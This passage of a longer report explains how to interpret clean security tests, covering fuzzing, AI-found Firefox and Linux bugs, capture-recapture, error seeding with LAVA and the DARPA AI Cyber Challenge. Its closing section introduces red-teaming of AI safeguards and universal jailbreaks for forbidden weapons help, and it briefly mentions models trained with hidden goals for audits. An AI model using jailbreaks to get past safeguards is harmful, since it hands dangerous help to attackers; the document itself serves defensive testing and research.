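The names of the other two phases suggest why a steady run of findings may end while flaws remain. An attacker who has learned enough tries the standard methods, then has to invent new ones when those run out. A ten-day penetration test probably ends before much invention has happened. If it comes back clean, the hospital has learned something about standard attacks and little about new ones. A test that stops during the learning phase provides even less evidence, though its report may give the same number of days.

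The phases are a hypothesis about attackers, and undergraduates may move through them differently from professionals. Machines are easier to measure.

### When each new flaw doubles the bill

A fuzzer can run on one computer or a thousand, so researchers can vary the effort precisely. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Their results depend on what the owner wants from the extra machines:

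- With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the *same* flaws in half the time.
- Finding a constant number of *additional* flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Each new flaw per day might require doubling them.

For instance, if one machine finds ten flaws in a day and each further flaw requires doubling the number of machines, finding 15 flaws in a day takes 32 machines and finding 20 takes 1,024. In *Fuzzing*, a summary of the paper, Reid (2020) quotes a comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one is harder to get than the last.

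Anderson's formula has the same shape, since each doubling of the search brings the same number of new flaws. But Böhme and Falk's horizontal axis is computing effort, so a change in the number of searchers can't explain the flattening.

This helps a defender who has fuzzed a program heavily until the fuzzer finds nothing more. An attacker with 32 machines and the same fuzzer will mostly rediscover what the defender's 1,024 machines already found. The clean result is then evidence about what an attacker with fewer machines could find using that fuzzer.

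But the result holds only for the same fuzzer. If it never calls a certain function, adding machines won't reveal the flaws in that function. Finding the next flaw may take a thousand more machines, or one person who rewrites the code so that the fuzzer can reach more of it, as Guido Vranken did with OpenVPN.

### Firefox in 2025 and 2026

Firefox offers a large test of what happens when a new kind of searcher arrives. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced monthly figures from a chart by Mozilla, the browser's maker:

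| Month | Security bugs fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

The linear model would have worked very well through 2025, when the monthly counts ranged from 17 to 31 and varied no more than chance would produce at a constant rate. For April 2026, it would have predicted about 22 fixes, roughly a twentieth of the actual number. The exponential model and Anderson's would have predicted even fewer. A logistic curve also can't rise again once it has flattened, because *B* is fixed.

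AI models made most of the difference. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that in February, Anthropic searched Firefox with its model Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks, 22 of which identified security flaws. The search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla then built its own search system, and a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 more flaws.

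Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to find bugs with models such as GPT-4 raised too many false alarms to be practical. The newer system tells a model that a particular file contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The model can run the test itself, which lets it discard ideas that do not work. Mozilla ran many such searches in parallel and added steps to remove duplicates and track repairs.

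Of the 423 bugs fixed in April, outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the rest, about 37 of them by fuzzing and other older techniques. So about 78 bugs did not come from Mozilla's AI system, and that number alone is more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Some of the outsiders may have used AI too, and the figures count fixes, so a month's total also depends on how many engineers are free to make them. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort.

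Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, although it does not normally build a full attack to check. An attacker would usually have to combine several such bugs to take over the browser. Two of the bugs the AI search found were 15 and 20 years old, so they were in Firefox while Shi and colleagues found it growing less vulnerable. Many other flaws remained even as fewer people were finding the familiar kinds.

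Even so, Mozilla thinks the supply of bugs is finite. The Next Web quotes its statement that it had not seen any bug that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". If that is right, the steady rate in 2025 reflected a shortage of expert hours more than of ideas, and enough cheap expert work could use up the flaws. AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, is less optimistic. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* accepts that the number of bugs is finite, but argues that each improvement in AI models also exposes flaws that nobody could find before.

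One of Mozilla's null results is better evidence that vulnerabilities are running out than a falling count of findings would be. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox (the barrier that confines the code handling a web page) by altering certain shared objects in the privileged part of the browser. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter these objects by default. Its logs later showed that the AI models had tried this escape many times and that the new design had blocked them. A falling count could mean that the searchers lacked ideas, but here the models had the idea and tried it.

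### Has the new curve begun to fall?

Mozilla wrote in May 2026 that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Later counts are hard to compare with April's. Mozilla's August advisory for Firefox 154 has 58 entries, but four of them cover groups of bugs found by staff. The three such groups in Firefox 150 contained 316 bugs in total. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has since begun to list each internally found memory bug separately. They warn that the number of CVE entries alone is not a reliable measure of security, because companies do not have to register flaws they find themselves.

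Firefox 159, released on 27 October, had 167 entries under the new rule. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026), an article on a Turkish software site, attributes 102 to Mozilla's team, 41 to OpenAI and 24 to independent researchers. The new rule changed how internal bugs are counted, so outsiders' reports make a fairer comparison. They total 65 in this release, which came two weeks after the previous one, compared with 41 in all of April. Outsiders were evidently not running out of flaws to find, but most of the increase came from another new searcher, OpenAI's security agent, which had 34 of the entries and none in the release before.

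Firefox 161 followed on 24 November with 110 fixes, according to International Business Times' *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules* (2026). That is a third fewer than in Firefox 159. It could be the start of a decline, but two releases are too few to tell, and Mozilla also published security fixes in smaller updates between them.

The Linux kernel had a similar jump in the number of CVEs fixed per release. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), from the Russian news site Linux.org.ru, reports on a graph of these fixes published by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions. The average was about 500 from version 6.9 to 6.19, and it passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2. Many of the fixed flaws may have been in the code for years.

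The Linux kernel's CVE counts include many flaws that an attacker could never use. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) notes that any fix for a weakness affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability can receive a CVE number, and that 432 appeared within two days in July. If the team counted the same way throughout, this definition inflates every figure and does not explain the rise. But the value of each find may be falling. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) describes many of the AI findings as low-priority, often in obscure drivers. One maintainer estimated that between a third and a half of 648 networking patches were minor, AI-driven changes. Further testing can therefore bring diminishing returns in importance while the count still rises.

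Some maintainers have responded by deleting old code, which removes undiscovered flaws along with the known ones. In April, a developer proposed removing nearly 28,000 lines of drivers for outdated network hardware.

By November, AI-written fixes had begun to outnumber AI-written bug reports in the part of the kernel that runs small programs for filtering network traffic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026). Torvalds thought that most other areas had not reached that point. When fixes outnumber reports, the maintainers are catching up with their backlog, but they could do that even if new flaws kept arriving at the same rate.

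### Clean tests from before a faster search

Anderson's result that attackers and defenders gain equally when searching gets easier does not apply to tests that defenders have already finished. Suppose testers have searched a program for ten years and a new tool then lets everyone search 20 times as fast. By his formula, testers using the tool would find flaws at 20 times the old rate on the first day, at 10 times the old rate after six months, and at the old rate only after nine and a half years. Until the defenders have repeated much of the search, an attacker with the tool has an advantage that no earlier clean report could have revealed.

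The calculation assumes the tool looks for the same flaws as before, only faster. If it can also find kinds of flaw that earlier testers always missed, the search for those starts on a new curve of diminishing returns, because ten years of testing removed none of them.

A fifth test by the same firm using the same methods would probably be clean whether there were no flaws left or the testers had run out of ideas. The hospital would learn more from a tester who works differently. If the new tester finds six serious flaws in a week, the earlier decline in findings mostly reflected the old testers' limits. If a new tester with a record of finding such flaws elsewhere also finds nothing, it becomes more likely that the repairs have left few to find.

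## Estimating how many flaws remain

If the hospital hires two testers who work separately, it can compare their lists to estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a pond. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. A week later they catch 80 fish, and 20 of these have marks. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the total, so the pond holds about 400.

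The first tester's findings play the part of the marked fish. Suppose the first tester finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws are on both lists. The first tester found a share *m*/*n*₂ of the second tester's flaws, and presumably about the same share of all *N* flaws. Setting *n*₁/*N* equal to *m*/*n*₂ gives

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

In the nine versions of a website that Finifter and Wagner studied, the reviewer found 71 flaws, the scanner found 39, and 19 were on both lists. The formula gives 71 × 39 / 19, or about 146 flaws. The two searches together found 91, which would leave about 55 undiscovered.

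This estimate works only if finding a flaw in the first search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the second. It also requires that nobody repairs flaws between the searches and that whoever compares the lists can tell when two reports describe the same flaw.

### Why 146 is a doubtful figure

All but one of the shared flaws were in team 5's version. Treating that version separately changes the result completely:

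| Versions | Reviewer | Scanner | Both | Estimated total | Estimated unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 5 | 30 | 21 | 18 | 35 | 2 |
| The other eight | 41 | 18 | 1 | 738 | 680 |
| All nine pooled | 71 | 39 | 19 | 146 | 55 |

The estimate of 738 depends on the single flaw found in both searches. With two shared flaws, the estimate would have been about half as large. For the seven versions with no shared flaws, the formula divides by zero.

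The two methods also tended to find different kinds of flaw. Sixteen of the reviewer's findings were weaknesses of a whole site, such as having no defence against other websites that send requests in a logged-in user's name. The scanner found none of these. Without these sixteen, the formula gives 113 flaws, of which 75 were known, so the estimate of unfound flaws drops from 55 to 38.

Specialisation makes the estimate too high, while flaws that are easy for everyone make it too low. In this table, a website has 100 flaws and each of two testers finds 50:

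| The two testers | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | Actually unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find every flaw equally easily | 25 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Both find 80% of one half, 20% of the other | 34 | 74 | 8 | 34 |
| Both find all of one half, none of the other | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Each finds 80% of the half where the other finds 20% | 16 | 156 | 72 | 16 |

The error comes from the covariance that also determines how well two testers complement each other. If *d*_A and *d*_B are their chances of finding a flaw, the expected overlap is

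*m* = *N* × (E[*d*_A] × E[*d*_B] + Cov(*d*_A, *d*_B)),

and the capture-recapture formula assumes that the covariance is zero. The hospital can't check this, because it has only the three counts. The third row of the table is the most dangerous for an owner. Two testers with the same blind spot produce identical lists, and the formula concludes that nothing is left.

### Flaws that only one tester found

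With more than two testers, an owner can use an estimate named after the statistician Anne Chao. Let *f*₁ be the number of flaws that exactly one tester found and *f*₂ the number that exactly two found. The estimated number that nobody found is

*f*₀ = *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

If testers keep finding the same flaws, *f*₁, the number of flaws found by only one tester, is small and few flaws should remain. If nearly all the flaws were each found by only one tester, many more probably remain.

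To see where the formula comes from, suppose a group of testers finds a flaw λ times on average, with the actual number varying at random. The chance that nobody finds it is e^(−λ), the chance that exactly one tester does is λe^(−λ), and the chance that exactly two do is λ²e^(−λ)/2. The first probability equals the square of the second divided by twice the third. This is exact if λ is the same for every flaw. If some flaws are harder to find than others, more remain unfound than the formula gives, so Chao's estimate is best read as a minimum. This assumes the testers are alike, and the estimate can still be too high if they specialise.

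The ten professionals on the university network found 49 flaws between them. Lin and colleagues list every finding by title, but the titles don't always show whether two testers found the same flaw. Four flaws appear to have had exactly two finders, including a remote desktop that needed no password. A few more pairs of titles may match, but the published totals limit the number of flaws with exactly two finders to eight. With so few testers, the estimate also has to be multiplied by 0.9.

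| Flaws with exactly two finders | With exactly one | Estimated unfound | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 189 | 238 |
| 6 | 40 | 120 | 169 |
| 8 | 39 | 86 | 135 |

On these figures, the ten testers together found between a fifth and just over a third of the flaws. The estimated number of flaws would be too high if the university repaired flaws between sessions or if testers split one problem into several findings, because either could raise *f*₁, which the formula squares.

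The AI system ARTEMIS provides a rough check. Its better version had nine valid findings, of which the professionals had already reported two to five, depending on how one matches the titles. Treating the professionals' findings as the first catch and ARTEMIS's as the second gives a total of 88 to 220 flaws. Even at the lowest estimate, the ten professionals would have missed about 39.

### How often a second searcher finds the same flaw

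Rediscovery happens when a second party independently finds a known flaw. If there are few flaws to find, this should happen often. Suppose the hospital knows of 20 flaws in its website and a new tester reports a list of flaws. The formula puts the total at 40 if half of the flaws on the list were already known, and at 400 if only one in 20 was.

The rediscovery rate also affects how useful a repair is. Fixing a flaw stops an attacker only if the attacker has found that flaw or would have found it later. When rediscovery is rare, as in Anderson's million-bug example, most repairs leave in place the flaw an attacker would use. Ozment's 2005 paper therefore examined the likelihood of rediscovery together with the social value of hunting for flaws.

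Rediscovery rates calculated from the studies already described vary enormously:

| Whose findings | Who else found them | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, team 5's website | Reviewer | 86% |
| Scanner, the other eight versions | Reviewer | 6% |
| A university tester | Another tester, picked at random | about 17% |
| The same, without the two commonest flaws | Another tester, picked at random | about 4% |
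| Three other methods on OpenMRS | Static analysis | 0.5% |

The rediscovery rate on the university network would be 17% with two easy flaws in the sample and 4% without them. For the same reason, we should expect a high rate among flaws that many people report to a bug bounty and a low rate among flaws that specialists found by unusual methods. Neither rate alone can show how many flaws exist.

AI models make duplicate reports harder to interpret. Suppose 200 bounty hunters each run the same model once on the hospital's website, and the model finds one flaw in 8% of runs, as o3 did with Heelan's login flaw. The hospital receives about 16 reports of it, 15 of them duplicates. This rediscovery rate of 94% is high because the hunters used the same model, so it doesn't suggest that hardly any flaws remain, as it normally would.

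### Estimating from a search that found nothing

When two reports are both clean, with no serious flaws on either list, capture-recapture and Chao's estimate both give zero divided by zero, so neither can estimate how many serious flaws remain. An owner could apply the formulas to minor flaws instead, but serious ones may be much harder to find.

In automated testing, testers can also count the different ways a program behaves. A fuzzing run that triggers no crash still produces thousands of these behaviours, and the rate at which new ones appear shows how much is still unexplored. Testers usually use the Good-Turing estimate for this. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through Alan Turing and the Enigma cipher machine, then applies it to fuzzing runs that find no vulnerability.

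Suppose a birdwatcher records 200 birds, including six whose species she saw only once. Any of those six would have been a new species if she had seen it last, but none of the other 194 would have been. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is therefore about 6/200, or 3%. In general, the estimate is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is now the number of species seen exactly once and *n* is the number of birds.

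Böhme (2018) applied this to software in *STADS*. Each input a fuzzer tries corresponds to a bird, and the path that input takes through the code corresponds to the bird's species. An input that crashes the program counts as a species of its own, so the chance that the next input reveals a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new crash. When a run has found no crashes, Böhme calls the chance that the next input causes one the residual risk.

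He ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. It never crashed. The first day went as follows:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
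| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The Good-Turing estimate supports continuing after 12 hours and stopping after 24. Someone who watched only the time since the last discovery would have been tempted to do the opposite.

Fuzzers are fast enough to cause many crashes even if only 0.8 in a million inputs crashes the program. At that rate, another 124.8 million inputs would trigger about 95 crashes. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants a limit of one in 100 million, which would still allow about one crash a day at AFL's speed. The rule of three gives a tighter limit for the first day, about 2.4 in 100 million, provided the inputs are independent and alike. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it shows how often the fuzzer still reaches something new.

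Böhme also used Chao's formula to estimate how many paths AFL could reach in total. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the formula gave an estimate of about 1,430 still missing. AFL found only 448 more in the rest of the week, and the estimate of missing paths at the end was 16. If that later estimate was right, 464 paths were missing at 12 hours, and the earlier estimate was about three times that number.

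These estimates cover only what the fuzzer can reach, as Böhme acknowledges. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, tried to estimate how much code that is. Working out exactly which code is reachable is at least as hard as the general problem of verifying software. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests more than 1,300 open-source projects, and GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that even projects enrolled for years can contain serious vulnerabilities. Fuzzing such a project could correctly yield a tiny estimate of residual risk, because the remaining flaws are in code that the fuzzer never runs.

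### One rare input, a thousand new pieces of code

In the libjpeg-turbo example, each input belongs to one species. Many fuzzing studies count pieces of code instead, and one input can run hundreds of them. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) uses an imaginary program to show how this can make the estimate invalid. After 99 inputs, the fuzzer has run four pieces of code exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 4%. The hundredth input enters a rarely used part of the program and raises the number of pieces run exactly once to 1,021. The estimate is now 1,021/100, or more than 1,000%, which is impossible for a probability.

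Their remedy is to count the inputs that ran at least one piece of code no other input ran, instead of counting the pieces themselves. In the example, three out of 100 inputs did so, and the estimate stays at a sensible 3%. On eight real programs, the typical error was about a fifth of the old method's. An owner who planned to stop once the estimate fell below a set threshold would have wasted seven times as much testing with the old method as with the new one.

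On four programs in which fuzzing did find bugs, the new estimates' average error still ranged from about 38 to 348 times the actual chance of triggering a bug, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for the old method. Both methods overestimated the risk because most new code contains no bug. Overestimating is safer for an owner worried about attackers, but it makes the figure nearly useless for comparing clean results from different programs.

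### Fuzzers that learn from their discoveries

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the fuzzer draws every input in the same way. Most modern fuzzers instead keep any input that reaches new code and try variations on it, so what the fuzzer saw earlier is a poor sample of what it will see next.

In Böhme's first tests, on six programs, his estimates became more accurate as the fuzzer AFL ran, even though it learns in this way. Learning fuzzers still needed their own methods, and *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) addressed the problem for greybox fuzzers, which track the code each input reaches.

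Lee and Böhme compared three such methods on their eight programs, measuring each against how often the fuzzer actually reached new code:

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Reset | about 2,600 times too low |
| Mean local | about 70 times too high |
| Mean local, corrected for inputs that reach many pieces of code | about 33 times too high |

Two analysts could therefore study the same fuzzing run and produce estimates tens of thousands of times apart. If an estimate is too high, the owner pays for unnecessary testing. The reset method is worse for security because, as Lee and Böhme warn, it could lead a researcher to believe that another vulnerability is far less likely than it is.

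An owner may not need the probability itself to decide when to stop. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues consider stopping a fuzzer when its discoveries fall below a set rate, such as ten new branches of code in 15 minutes, and ask how well one can predict that rate. Stopping this way can save computing time, but a low rate may mean only that this particular fuzzer is stuck.

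Some researchers have more recently proposed waiting until further fuzzing would add little information. They suggest this happens when the number of pieces of code reached exactly once has fallen to the number reached exactly twice. From then on, they expect the number of undiscovered pieces to be no larger than the number reached once. If every piece were equally easy to reach, about 14% would still be undiscovered at that point and 27% would have been reached once, so the rule would hold. After a day on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had not got to that point, with 95 paths reached once and 42 reached twice. The ten professionals were much further from it. For every flaw that appeared on exactly two of their lists, between five and ten appeared on only one.

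The proposal is difficult to check on real programs because they aren't so even and nobody knows how much of their code is reachable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) suggests using artificial programs in which the amount of reachable code is known. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to do this with automatically generated programs whose code is all reachable. They will also run fuzzers on real programs with the learning switched on and off. If the two sets of estimates agree once the counts are equal, learning was probably the source of the error. They published the plan before running the experiments, so the proposal has not yet been tested in this way.

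## Measuring how much a tester misses

The estimates of missed flaws so far are based on the flaws testers found. An owner can measure the misses directly by planting known flaws before the test. Scientists call this a positive control. If a test detects nothing in a sample known to contain its target, the test is at fault. The experiment in which 30 developers reviewed code with seven known flaws worked this way, and AI researchers have trained hidden goals into models to see whether others discover them.

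The idea came to software from air defence. Operators who watched a radar screen for eight hours might see nothing unusual, so the system showed them artificial aircraft. This kept them alert and measured how many they noticed. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested doing the same to programmers, and in 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM used the idea to estimate how many errors remain in a program, a method called error seeding.

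### Eight out of ten

Suppose the hospital puts ten flaws into a copy of its appointments website, and a tester finds eight of them along with 12 real ones. If the tester finds real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, the 12 are about 80% of the real flaws, so the site had 15 and three remain. This is the fish-pond calculation again, with the planted flaws as the marked fish:

real flaws = real flaws found × flaws planted / planted flaws found.

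If the tester finds no real flaws, this formula gives zero whether the tester found one planted flaw or all ten. For a clean report, it is more useful to treat the share of planted flaws found as an estimate of the detection probability *d* and put that into Bayes' theorem. The table does this for a site with a 60% chance of having one serious flaw and no chance of having more:

| Planted flaws found | Estimate of *d* | 95% interval for *d* | Chance that the serious flaw remains after a clean report |
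|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% | 55% (40% to 59%) |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 19% to 81% | 43% (22% to 55%) |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% | 23% (4% to 45%) |

The intervals are wide because ten is a small sample. A tester who finds only 44% of such flaws would still find eight or more out of ten about one time in 40.

A small control can therefore discredit a clean report more easily than it can support one. If the tester finds only two of the ten planted flaws, the hospital knows the report is weak evidence. But the hospital needed *d* to be at least 93% to bring the chance of a flaw below 10%. To show that it is, the tester would have to find about 40 planted flaws without missing any.

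The hospital should also keep the number of planted flaws secret. A tester who knows there are ten may keep searching until they find them all, and the score would then overstate how well they do in an ordinary test.

### How LAVA plants a bug

All of this assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. If the tester finds 80% of the planted flaws but would find only 20% of the real ones, the chance of a remaining flaw is 55%, not 23%. Planting realistic flaws by hand is also slow, so researchers have tried to automate it.

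The best-known system for this is LAVA, which Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, in *LAVA*, presented in 2016. It works on programs written in C:

1. LAVA runs the program on a sample input and tracks where each byte of the input goes.
2. It picks four bytes that the program reads but hardly uses.
3. It picks a later point at which the program reads or writes memory.
4. It adds code there that makes the program access the wrong part of memory if those four bytes have one particular value.

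In one example, the value is the four bytes that encode the letters "lava". Four random bytes have about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching it, so ordinary use almost never triggers the bug. LAVA also produces an input that triggers the bug, which proves the bug is real. Adding a bug to a program of about 13,000 lines took about 15 seconds.

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues planted 2,265 bugs in four small programs, then ran a fuzzer and a symbolic execution tool on each program for five hours. Symbolic execution works out mathematically what input would lead to each part of a program. The fuzzer found 16 bugs and the symbolic execution tool found 27, with two in common, so together they missed 98%. Most of the planted bugs were in a single program, though. In the other three, the tools found 23 of 129.

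These results also test the capture-recapture formula, because the true total is known. The formula gives 16 × 27 / 2, or 216 bugs, from the two tools' lists, which is less than a tenth of the number in the programs.

### Planted bugs against real ones

A tester's score depends largely on which flaws were planted. In another of LAVA's test sets, the same fuzzer found none of the 12 bugs that required one exact value, but 79% of the 14 that could be triggered by one in every 2,048 values. Neither figure can be taken as the fuzzer's chance of finding a real bug, because nobody knows which kind real bugs resemble.

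Tools can also be tuned to the planting method. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reported that relatively simple techniques find all the bugs in the four programs, because the bugs follow a simple pattern. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tested one such technique. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs in a day, but 655 when they gave it a list of the constants in each program, which included many of the secret values. The list probably did little to help AFL find bugs that LAVA hadn't planted.

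Bundt and colleagues also compared planted bugs with real ones. They ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time in total, mostly on programs from a bug-finding contest that used LAVA. Three of the programs contained 204 planted bugs and at least 50 already publicly reported real ones. The fuzzers found 155 of the planted bugs and none of the real ones.

Part of that gap comes from the set-up. Most of the real bugs corrupt memory without causing a crash, and the researchers had not switched on AddressSanitizer, which would have detected this. The 17 real bugs they examined in one program appear only when it runs with options the test did not use. The fuzzers therefore had no chance of finding many of the 50.

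But the planted bugs were also in easier places. LAVA can plant a bug only in code that its sample input reaches, and 172 of the 204 were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Bundt and colleagues traced two real bugs that did not need AddressSanitizer, and reaching either one required getting through at least two functions outside that code. People had fuzzed this program for years and presumably removed its easy bugs. Earlier testers have presumably done the same for any system that has been tested several times, so an owner who plants new flaws in it will probably overestimate how well the next tester finds the old ones.

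Planted bugs can also lead to an overestimate of how much a tester misses. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) reports that two static analysers detected none of LAVA's 69 single-bug programs. Static analysers have found real flaws in OpenMRS, so the zero score mainly shows that LAVA's bugs are the wrong control for these tools.

LAVA does not plant errors of logic, flaws in cryptography, or leaks through timing and similar signals, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues doubted that it would ever be able to. These kinds of flaw include both the negative number of holiday days that most reviewers missed and the leak in Infineon's chips.

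### Sixty-three planted flaws and seven machines

The largest public test of this kind for automated testers was the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. Seven teams entered systems that used AI models to find and repair flaws without human help.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

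| | Number | Share of the 63 planted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 | 68% |
| Real flaws found besides | 18 | |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 | |

Even organisers who plant the flaws can miscount them. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, which would have meant that 77% were found, but later corrected the total.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the event, defines a task as any successful proof of a flaw, patch, check of somebody else's report, or bundle of these, so $152 is not the cost of finding a flaw. The slides put total spending on computing and AI models at $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws found. That total covers seven systems that were all doing the same work.

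The 86% is also the combined score of all seven systems. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by organisers and competitors, lists each team's valid proofs. The winner, Team Atlanta, had the most with 43, so no system alone proved more than 68% of the planted flaws. An owner who ran only the best system would have missed at least 20 of them.

A score of 86% is probably higher than ordinary testing would achieve. For 30 of the 63 flaws, the organisers showed the systems a recent code change in which they had planted the flaw. A tester searching a whole program would not know which change to examine. Zhang and colleagues also found that plain fuzzing could detect 34 of the 63 flaws in a laboratory.

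Mills's formula assumes that the systems found real flaws at the same rate as planted ones. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws instead of 18, which by this formula means the software had about 29 in total and only four remain. That is hard to believe of 24 projects with nearly ten million lines of code between them. Unlike the planted flaws, which were new, the real ones had probably survived years of fuzzing.

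Still, systems that scored well on planted flaws also had some success with real ones. All seven found at least one. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams found 83 vulnerabilities in a follow-up programme that ended the following March, but nobody knows how many they missed.

The planted flaws were perhaps most useful for exposing failures that had little to do with skill and could otherwise have looked like clean results. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to two systems dropping out of contention. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded a correct answer.

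### What an ordinary owner can do

The hospital can't build a contest, but its old reports describe realistic flaws that it can reuse. The first three yearly tests found 18 serious flaws. The hospital's developers could put these back into a private copy of the site and give that copy to a new tester who has not seen the reports. If the tester finds 15 of the 18, the estimate of *d* is 83%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 96%.

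Old flaws are real, but earlier testers found them, so they are probably easier to find than the ones that remain. The six that turned up only in the second and third years make a harder control, and a tester who finds all of the first year's flaws but none of those six is probably repeating the first year's search. Publicly known flaws are less suitable. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues warn that sets of these flaws become less useful over time because tool makers train their tools on them, and Bundt and colleagues say that such flaws favour methods like those that found them.

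The hospital can also give two teams identical copies of the site without telling either about the other, so that neither leaves part of the work to the other. If one team finds three serious flaws and the other submits a clean report, the hospital knows that the second team missed them. If both reports are clean, only planted flaws can show whether the teams missed anything.

The easiest check is to compare the tester's log with the website's own records. If the site has 120 pages and the tester opened 90, the tester had almost no chance of finding a flaw on any of the other 30. A tester can open a page without noticing its flaws, so the log can prove that the search had gaps but not that it was thorough. A log with too little detail may not even prove the gaps. Zhang and colleagues often could not determine whether a system had missed a planted flaw because it lacked the ability or because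 something had broken, since the logs recorded too little. They recommend recording intermediate results, decisions and the state of the machines.

### What a clean report should state

For the hospital's website, a clean report might describe the search like this:

| Item | Example | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 80 hours, 55 of them by hand | Scans left running overnight are not expert attention |
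| People | Two testers, neither a specialist in encryption | It shows which kinds of flaw they might not recognise |
| Tools | Names, versions and settings | A detector that was switched off finds nothing |
| Coverage | 90 of 120 pages, no cancellations | Flaws elsewhere had almost no chance of detection |
| Controls | 8 of 10 planted flaws found, both misses in the booking rules | It gives an estimate of *d* and shows where it is low |

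The last row should also state who planted the flaws and how, because a score on LAVA's bugs means something different from a score on last year's bugs.

Existing standards cover parts of this. The NIST handbook recommends a log, and Common Criteria requires test records, both of which help a reader see what the testers did. Neither standard requires results on planted flaws, so a report can fully meet either one without giving a measured detection probability.

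Testing companies have little reason to volunteer their miss rate. A company that reports finding eight of ten planted flaws admits missing two, and may look worse than a competitor that never measured its misses. A client who wants the figure therefore has to ask every bidder for it, and preferably have someone other than the bidder plant the flaws.

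## AI safeguards that testers fail to break

AI developers also pay red-teamers to try to get a model to give help that its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. These red-teamers sometimes find nothing serious.

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop a model from giving such help. The developer can train the model to refuse, and can add classifiers, which are separate programs that read the conversation and cut it off if it looks dangerous. A jailbreak is a way past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests.

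In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their example, an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. A real attacker who fails at one step could try again or look for the answer elsewhere.

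### Two months without a universal jailbreak

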